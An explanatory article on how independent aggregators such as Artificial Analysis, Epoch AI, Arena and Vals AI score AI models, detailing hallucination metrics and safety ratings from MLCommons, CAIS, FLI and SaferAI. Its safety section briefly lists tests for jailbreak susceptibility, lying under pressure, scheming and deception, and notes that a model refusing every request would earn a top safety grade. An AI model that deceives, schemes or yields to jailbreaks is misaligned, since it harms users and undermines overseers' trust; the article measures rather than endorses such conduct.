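# How independent AI rankings shape public and market views of model reliability

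## Who ranks AI models, and what can a ranking say about reliability?

Several organisations test AI models that other companies build and publish the results as rankings. Artificial Analysis, Arena, Epoch AI and Vals AI are among the best known. Many readers, such as a firm choosing a chatbot, a reporter with an afternoon to cover a release or an investor comparing two AI developers, rely on these rankings because they cannot run the tests themselves. Testing is slow and costs money. In Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), a ranking of models on professional work, the leading model needed about 44 minutes and $18 for each test.

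People who know the field well also cite these rankings. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a small Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model almost thirty times its size. He called Qwen "a truly astonishing model".

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public list of models ranked by score. A composite index is a weighted sum of scores from several benchmarks. An aggregator is an organisation, other than the developer, that collects or runs benchmarks on many models and publishes comparable results. Aggregators differ widely in what they include in their composite indexes.

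### What goes into the number

Two former consultants, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, founded the San Francisco company Artificial Analysis. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, The Economist, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve System among those that have cited it publicly. Its main public product is the Intelligence Index, a simple weighted average of benchmark scores. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, version 5.0 uses nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each benchmark counts for between 5% and 15% of the total, and the most heavily weighted include long office assignments, changes to open-source software and 3,000 factual questions. Benchmarks worth 60% of the total have private test sets, whose questions or answers are unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them.

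Somebody has to choose those weights and the graders. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved some of its grading to a newer language model. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, more than the gap between Qwen and GLM that Willison noticed.

A weighted average works only if every model sits the same tests. Over a few years that stops being possible, because leading models reach saturation: they score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, and testers move on to harder ones. Epoch AI, a research group, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. It draws on 41 benchmarks and borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

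$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch AI's software estimates all three quantities together from the scores, using models that took several benchmarks as the links between them. The scale itself is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

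Forecasters like the ECI because it gives them one long series. Benjamin Todd used it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* to look for signs that progress was speeding up, and noted that Anthropic publishes its own version in the documents that accompany its models. But a single score can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular areas. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* that Anthropic's models were better at software and worse at mathematics than their general score implied.

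The Vals AI index weights its tests by each sector's share of US GDP, so finance counts for 52% of the score, coding 37%, law 8% and tax 3%. Vals AI calls this "a vast oversimplification", and its results show that the top-ranked model isn't always the best one for a particular job. On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 70.06% and Gemini 4 Neon third with 69.23%. But Fable averaged about 26% on the two legal benchmarks, compared with about 38% for Neon, and scored 32% on tax, compared with Neon's 55%.

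Other organisations grade safety. The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page describes a five-step grade, from Poor to Excellent, for how often a chat system gives harmful answers to hazardous prompts. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), cites these grades. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies rather than models. Seven experts marked nine developers on their safety practices, and Anthropic received the highest overall mark, a C+. News outlets report these marks, as Axios did in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

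### How Arena turns votes into a score

Arena ranks AI models by votes, with no fixed tasks or answer key. It began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, then became a company called LMArena, and later shortened its name to Arena. Andy Konwinski, whose fund invested in LMArena, called its method "a de facto standard". By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

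A visitor to the site types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

Arena then treats each vote as the result of a game between two players and fits a statistical model called Bradley-Terry to all the games at once. Bradley-Terry gives every AI model a single strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. The fitted strengths are those that make the actual votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

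The site at first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits people, who improve with practice. Most AI models do not change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave this reason for switching from Elo in *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023). It also warned that developers can change a model they host themselves without telling anyone.

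The last step puts the strengths on the chess scale. There, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win this share of votes:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The 400 in the Elo formula is a chess convention. The US Chess Federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Arpad Elo scaled the formula so that a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, according to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). A copy of Arena's earlier code on Hugging Face uses the same constant.

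A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes, since $1/(1 + 10^{-50/400}) \approx 0.57$. Leads at the top of the table are much smaller than 50 points.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Where such a lead occurred on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | First over second, software and IT prompts |
| 7 | 51.0% | First over second, all text prompts |
| 26 | 53.7% | First over tenth, all text prompts |
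| 50 | 57.1% | |
| 200 | 76.0% | |

A rating gap of this size can have several explanations. In 2023 LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152, a gap equivalent to the March version winning 57% of votes between them. Users may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also thought that the people voting might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison might be unfair because the March version had never been compared with the newer models.

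Arena also publishes a margin of error for each score and uses the margins to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. If two spreads overlap, Arena treats the models as tied. In the sample data that came with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code that computes the leaderboards, the plain rank column put OpenAI's o3 fourth and its chatgpt-4o-latest fifth, even though about one point separated their scores and each had a margin some 13 points wide.

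Voters also like long, well-formatted answers, which a developer can supply without improving the content. Arena addresses this with "style control". In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang made the calculation account for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, as well as the strengths of the two models. They divided the gap in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter a lot between short answers and hardly at all between long ones. The calculation then estimates how many votes length alone attracts and removes that effect from the models' scores.

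Length mattered most, and adjusting for style changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the adjustment can go too far, because an answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may well be better for it. Li and colleagues concede that their data cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality, and they propose randomised trials to do so.

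Style control does not correct for factual errors in a short, tidy answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Arena's voters choose their own prompts and may know more about them than crowd workers would. But a vote records which answer someone preferred, and people often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

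### Capability, safety and reliability

LMArena announced its $100 million in seed funding under a headline about "the future of AI reliability", and Vals AI describes its benchmarks as measuring "capability and reliability". Reliability is how far a person can depend on a model in ordinary use. It differs from capability, which is what the model can do at its best, and from safety, which is how far it avoids causing harm, including when a user is trying to cause it. A highly capable model may solve a problem that defeats most experts and then fail on the same problem the next day, and a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still invent football scores.

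Reliability itself has at least four parts, and the rankings capture them unevenly.

The most obvious meaning of reliability is giving true answers. Benchmarks with an answer key measure this directly within the subjects they cover. Arena measures it only to the extent that voters notice errors.

A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives a model the same zero for saying "I don't know" as for a confident mistake, so guessing can only help its score. Artificial Analysis does penalise wrong guesses, through a measure it calls the hallucination rate, but that measure makes up 5% of its index, so a model could improve it by twenty percentage points and gain one point overall.

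Consistency means getting the same task right every time, which an average score doesn't show. Artificial Analysis runs four of its nine benchmarks once and the other five three or five times, but repeating a benchmark only makes the average more stable. Suppose two models each attempt a benchmark's 66 tasks three times. One passes the same 44 tasks on every run and fails the other 22, while the second passes each task on two of the three runs. Both score 67%, but the first is far easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

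The last part of reliability is staying within instructions, which means doing what the user asked and nothing the user ruled out. One benchmark in the Intelligence Index, AutomationBench-AA, has models carry out office workflows in business software and gives zero credit for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail. But a model that fails to finish the task also gets zero credit, even though the two failures are very different for a company whose customer records are at stake.

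A high rank on a general index is decent evidence of capability but weaker evidence of reliability. Stanford HAI found that the gap between top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. This makes the weakness more important, because a single general score is least able to distinguish models by those qualities.

### Three meanings of "independent"

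Vals AI calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" in *About Vals*, and Artificial Analysis calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI". "Independent" can mean that an aggregator runs its own tests instead of copying developers' figures. Artificial Analysis says in *Capability Indexes Methodology* that it does this for every benchmark in its indexes for particular professions. The ECI only partly meets this standard, because Epoch AI combines results from its own runs and outside leaderboards with scores from developers' reports. Epoch AI admits that developers may have selected favorable scores.

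Independence can also mean that no developer owns the aggregator. Artificial Analysis names individual backers such as Nat Friedman and Andrew Ng. The venture firm a16z and the University of California's investment arm led LMArena's seed round. No developer is on either list, but investors in an aggregator may also hold stakes in developers.

"Independent" can also mean that the aggregator takes no money from the companies it ranks, which is much rarer. Arena sells evaluations to model developers, and Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind the ECI, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own independent product. Artificial Analysis (2025) has offered developers a paid product-launch service that includes "independent validation", which can be independent in the first two senses but not in this third one.

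## How does an index score a model's tendency to give false answers?

Of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, only AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, gives a model credit for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. The test measures both how many facts a model can recall and whether it refrains from answering when it can't recall one (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model has no web search or other tools, so it must rely on what it retained from training.

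### Writing and grading the questions

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, and people only reviewed and validated them.

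The agent also revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on having seen a particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer doesn't test knowledge of Python.

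Artificial Analysis then tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test hard. The scores therefore reflect how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. A hallucination rate of 50% on this test does not mean that half of a model's everyday answers are false. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their results to easier or harder questions. They also note that most of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and that GPT-5's phrasing may suit OpenAI's models.

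Before each question, the model receives an instruction to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than getting it wrong. A second language model, at first Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is "not attempted", also called an abstention.

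Some borderline rulings are debatable. One question asks who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the rules count that as abstaining, even though Ginet is the right answer. The grader's instructions also treat 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini as the grader because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models. A few odd rulings barely affect a score over thousands of questions, though they matter more for a model that makes very few mistakes.

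### From grades to scores

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions. Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from them:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Each correct answer adds a point, each incorrect answer subtracts one, and abstentions and partially correct answers don't change the total. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

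Accuracy and the net score both divide by the total number of questions, but the hallucination rate divides only by the number that the model failed to answer correctly. It therefore measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer, not how often the model is wrong overall.

Suppose two invented models, C and D, each answer 1,000 questions, with no partially correct answers.

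| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 |
| Abstentions | 80 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 120/200 = 60% | 180/600 = 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |
| Net score | 68 | 22 |

D's hallucination rate is half of C's, but D gives 60 more wrong answers because it has three times as many failures. Its rate is lower because it abstains so often. Almost a third of the answers D gives are false, so a user also has more reason to doubt an answer from D than one from C.

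The two rates are also based on different questions. C's rate comes from the 200 questions it did not answer correctly, while D's comes from 600 questions, at least 400 of which C answered correctly. The comparison therefore sets C's behavior on questions that are very hard for C against D's behavior on a mixture of hard and fairly easy ones.

If $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

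$$H(1-A)$$

and nobody can work it out from the hallucination rate alone.

Real models can differ in the same way. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16% on the first version of the test. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and an accuracy of 63%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By the formula above, Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Astra about 19%. Haiku's net score works out at about −6, while Astra's was 43.

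The net score can also hide differences in how often models are right and wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 on the same version, one point below Astra. With 6,000 questions, the choice of questions alone could move a gap like that by about two points, so the two were level. But out of every 1,000 questions, Argon would get 500 right and about 75 wrong, while Astra would get 630 right and about 190 wrong.

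Which of them is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. On these figures, Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm could be far greater than that for a question about a drug dose, and much smaller for a list of ideas that somebody will check anyway. C is better than D whatever the penalty for wrong answers, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

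Jackson and colleagues admit that deducting a full point for a wrong answer may be too harsh. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead. Under that rule, Astra would lead Argon by about seven points.

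### Do more capable models score higher?

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, its Intelligence Index did not yet include the test, so Jackson and colleagues could compare the two as separate measures. They found that models with high general capability did not reliably get high net scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b ranked high on the general index but did badly on factual reliability because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that most general benchmarks placed well behind the leaders, had a better net score than the newer and more capable Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

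The evidence for this is a chart of the models and a few striking cases. Jackson and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, so they show large exceptions but not how weak the overall link is. They also found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This is what one would expect if larger models learn more facts, while how often a model answers "I don't know" depends more on how its developer trained it.

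The best model also varied by field. Grok 4 came first in health and in science, GPT-5.1 came first in business, and Claude 4.1 Opus took the other three fields, including law. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

A similar comparison today would be partly circular, because results from AA-Omniscience now make up 15% of the Intelligence Index. The index and the net score now agree more closely on the top models. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on both, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second on both. But Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and Opus's was 50%, so models one point apart on the index can still differ greatly in how often they guess.

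### The latest rates

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This score is from version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and omits questions that had become too easy, so the change of test does not explain the rise.

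Hallucination rates vary much more among the leading models than their general scores do. The table gives the rates on version 1.1 and, where an accuracy figure is available to calculate it, the share of all questions answered wrongly. The November rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Reported | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
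|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October 2026 | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October 2026 | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | October 2026 | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | October 2026 | 50% | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | November 2026 | 55% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | November 2026 | 59% | |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis usually reports the leading models at their highest setting, which is "high" for Argon and "max" for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but a customer may well choose a cheaper setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at max effort and 35 at low effort, where each task cost about a tenth as much. Its ranking at max effort is therefore a poor guide to how it performs at low effort, and a hallucination rate is similarly incomplete without the effort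 setting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is nine points above its predecessor's, but the newer model also ranked second for accuracy on this test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If it answered 70% of the questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean it answered about 18% of all questions wrong, roughly the same as Opus 5.5. If it answered only 60% correctly, it would have answered about 24% wrong. The higher hallucination rate shows that the model has become more willing to guess, but it isn't enough to establish whether users get more false answers.

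At max effort, the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it rarely declined a question it couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cut this rate to 51% without losing accuracy. Keeping accuracy matters to users because a model can become more cautious by declining more questions of every kind, including ones it would have answered correctly.

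A model can also have a very low rate without leading on other measures. In early November 2026, Command A+ had the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 14%, but was not in the top three for accuracy or net score. Comparing rates across versions of the test is also unreliable. Between September and October 2026, as version 1.1 replaced the original, Argon's reported rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%.

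### What the rate is worth in the Intelligence Index

Most readers see the Intelligence Index and never open the page for AA-Omniscience. When it launched version 5 of the index in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set these weights:

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete long office assignments | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in business software | 5% |
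| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes that an open-source project would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish technical jobs by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
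| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts and admit ignorance | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The index does not include the net score.

This formula still puts C ahead of D. C would earn 8 index points for its 80% accuracy and 2 for its 40% non-hallucination rate, for a total of 10. D would earn 4 and 3.5, for a total of 7.5. But the formula gives more credit for extreme caution than the net score does. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn the full 5 points for non-hallucination. That is the same total as a model that answered every question and got half of them right, which would earn all 5 of its points for accuracy.

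The widest gap in the table of current rates is the 55 percentage points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In the index it is worth

$$55 \times 0.05 = 2.75 \text{ points.}$$

An 18-point lead on any one of the benchmarks that carry a 15% weight, such as FrontierCode, would be worth about the same.

How much 2.75 points matters depends on where a model ranks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed with about 62, Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. The 2.75 points between guessing on most unknown questions and guessing on almost none are therefore slightly less than the gap between first and second place, and more than the gap between second and third. If GPT-6.2 Astra had kept its accuracy and guessed as rarely as Argon, it would have nearly matched Fable's score.

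The hallucination rate can therefore change the order of closely ranked models but can't do much more, because a 55-point gap already covers most of the possible range. When version 5 came out, Argon's low rate earned it 2.3 more points for non-hallucination than GPT-6 Astra received, but Argon still finished behind, 50 to 57. A reader who saw only those totals would have no reason to suspect that Argon was far less likely to invent an answer.

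Giving the rate a small weight is defensible because the index is meant to measure general capability, and a model that declines to guess but can't write working software is of little use to a programmer. Because of the weakness that C and D illustrate, a heavier weight could also reward models that know less. But a buyer who cares mainly about false answers needs the accuracy and hallucination figures themselves.

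### Other measures with the same name

Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different calculations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. OpenAI gives results for two of its older models on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions. The newer of the two, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The other, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%.

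The two rates are 26% and 75% by OpenAI's definition, and 33% and 99% when Artificial Analysis's formula is applied to the same answers. Both methods put the models in the same order here, but anyone who compared one company's figure with the other's would be badly misled. o4-mini would rank slightly higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Published figures can differ even more than this. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis had measured 51%. The choice of denominator can't explain the whole gap, because even as a share of all questions, Astra's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience came to about 19%. The questions or testing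 conditions must also have differed.

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a firm's own documents, uses a different measure. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the hallucination leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The leaderboard tests the second step. Vectara gives the model an article to summarize, and a detection model called HHEM checks whether the article supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

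Vectara later replaced its articles with a harder set, also unpublished, to better distinguish the leading models. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*, the new set has more than 7,700 articles, from 50 to 24,000 words long. The leaderboard also lists each model's answer rate, so readers can see whether a model made fewer errors by declining to summarise.

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model's answers from memory are true, while Vectara's leaderboard tests whether its summary is faithful to a text it is given. These standards can conflict. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful and passes. A summary that silently corrects the year may fail because the article doesn't support the change, even though the corrected year would be the right answer on AA-Omniscience.

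The two tests may not rank models in the same order. A small model with little stored knowledge could still summarise a document faithfully, while a model with a lot of stored knowledge could add true details that the document doesn't support. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little stored knowledge but often indicate when they lack an answer, may suit work in which the software looks up the facts.

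The latest update to Vectara's ranking that DEV.co records is from May 2026, before the current leaders, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, launched, so it has no results to compare with their AA-Omniscience rates. Until both organisations have tested the same models, a low rate on one list is weak evidence of a low rate on the other. A law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts would learn more from Vectara's kind of test, and someone who asks a chatbot for facts without giving it any documents would learn more from AA-Omniscience.

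Vectara's grading task is also harder, since matching "24.8" to a reference answer is simple compared with deciding whether every statement in a summary follows from a long article. When true rates are low, grading errors can greatly distort the result. Suppose 3% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and the grader catches all of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. The published rate would then be almost 8%. The paper on Vectara's leaderboards describes limitations in current detectors and introduces a second grader, FaithJudge, a language model that works from examples of hallucinations marked by people. According to the paper, FaithJudge substantially improved automated grading, and Vectara built an enhanced leaderboard around it. That leaderboard covers question-answering as well as summaries, so its rates are not interchangeable with those from the original one either.

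## What do safety ratings grade, and do they agree?

Some safety ratings grade a model by counting its bad replies to test prompts. Others grade the company that built it, based on its policies, research and record. The two kinds of rating can differ because a careful company may still release a model that is easy to trick.

### Testing the model

AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. For each language, MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts, half public for practice and half private for the official test. Each prompt is a single message that imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. A set of language models is tuned to flag replies that break the rules.

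MLCommons grades a system against a reference that combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if it breaks the rules less than half as often as the reference, "Good" if it does so between half and one and a half times as often, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" above that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules.

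Suppose the reference breaks the rules on 120 of 12,000 prompts. A system that breaks them on 150 is rated Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 60, the same system would be rated Fair, even though it hasn't changed.

In September 2025, the English table listed 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. None received a grade of Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's small Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE were graded Very Good, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B were graded Good. Mistral Large was graded Fair on its own but Good when a filter checked its output, so a buyer needs the grade for the exact setup they plan to use.

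MLCommons has tested many more models since then, reaching 109 across all its AILuminate tests by May 2026, according to its report *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. These tests include a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but the report leaves out the models' names. Stanford HAI notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good ratings in normal use, but that every model tested was less safe under adversarial prompts.

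Some models are missing because their developers prohibited testing or asked for the results to be omitted. The French results list xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and an NVIDIA model as opted out in this way. MLCommons also warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems but can't show that a model is safe. The grade counts only harmful replies, so a model that refused every request would be graded Excellent.

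The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests a wider range of behaviour. The Risk Index on its AI Dashboard averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains:

| Test | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Help with biology questions that could be misused |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to jailbreaks |
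| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | More confidence than the model's accuracy justifies |
| MASK | Lying under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Scheming and deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Deliberate harm in text adventure games |

A plain average lets good results on one test cancel bad results on another. If a model became 30 points worse at refusing dangerous biology questions, its overall risk score would rise by only five points, and it could offset that rise by being less overconfident in an exam.

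When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest model, with a score of 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's text and vision capability rankings but came ninth on risk. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) included the tests in the evidence for its AI Safety Index.

### Judging the company

The fourth and current edition of that index came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Future of Life Institute staff gathered the evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmark results, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about.

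Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. FLI converted their letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Current harms, with nine indicators, therefore counts as much as existential safety, with four.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. xAI failed with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and FLI listed its grade as a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the report's text. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none got more than a D+.

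FLI can't check most of what companies say about themselves and admits it must assume official reports are truthful. Some indicators also reward agreement with a particular view of AI policy, such as endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another indicator is whether the company filled in FLI's survey.

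SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has a much narrower subject, the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

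Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and a firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four areas (risk identification, analysis and treatment) and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency. The overall score is an equally weighted average of the four areas.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but companies could also do much better by adopting each other's practices.

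Their scores measure what a company has promised in writing, not whether the promise is good or whether the company keeps it. For instance, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. One of FLI's reviewers thought the company's retreat from its earlier commitment to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI last updated the ratings on its website in July 2026, according to FLI.

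### Where the ratings disagree

The table shows how three of the ratings treat the same developers.

| Developer | AILuminate, English (2024 models) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very Good | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Good | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google | Very Good (Gemma), Good (Gemini) | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Good | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
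| xAI | | F (0.65) | 16% |
| Mistral | Fair, or Good with a filter | F (0.33) | no framework |

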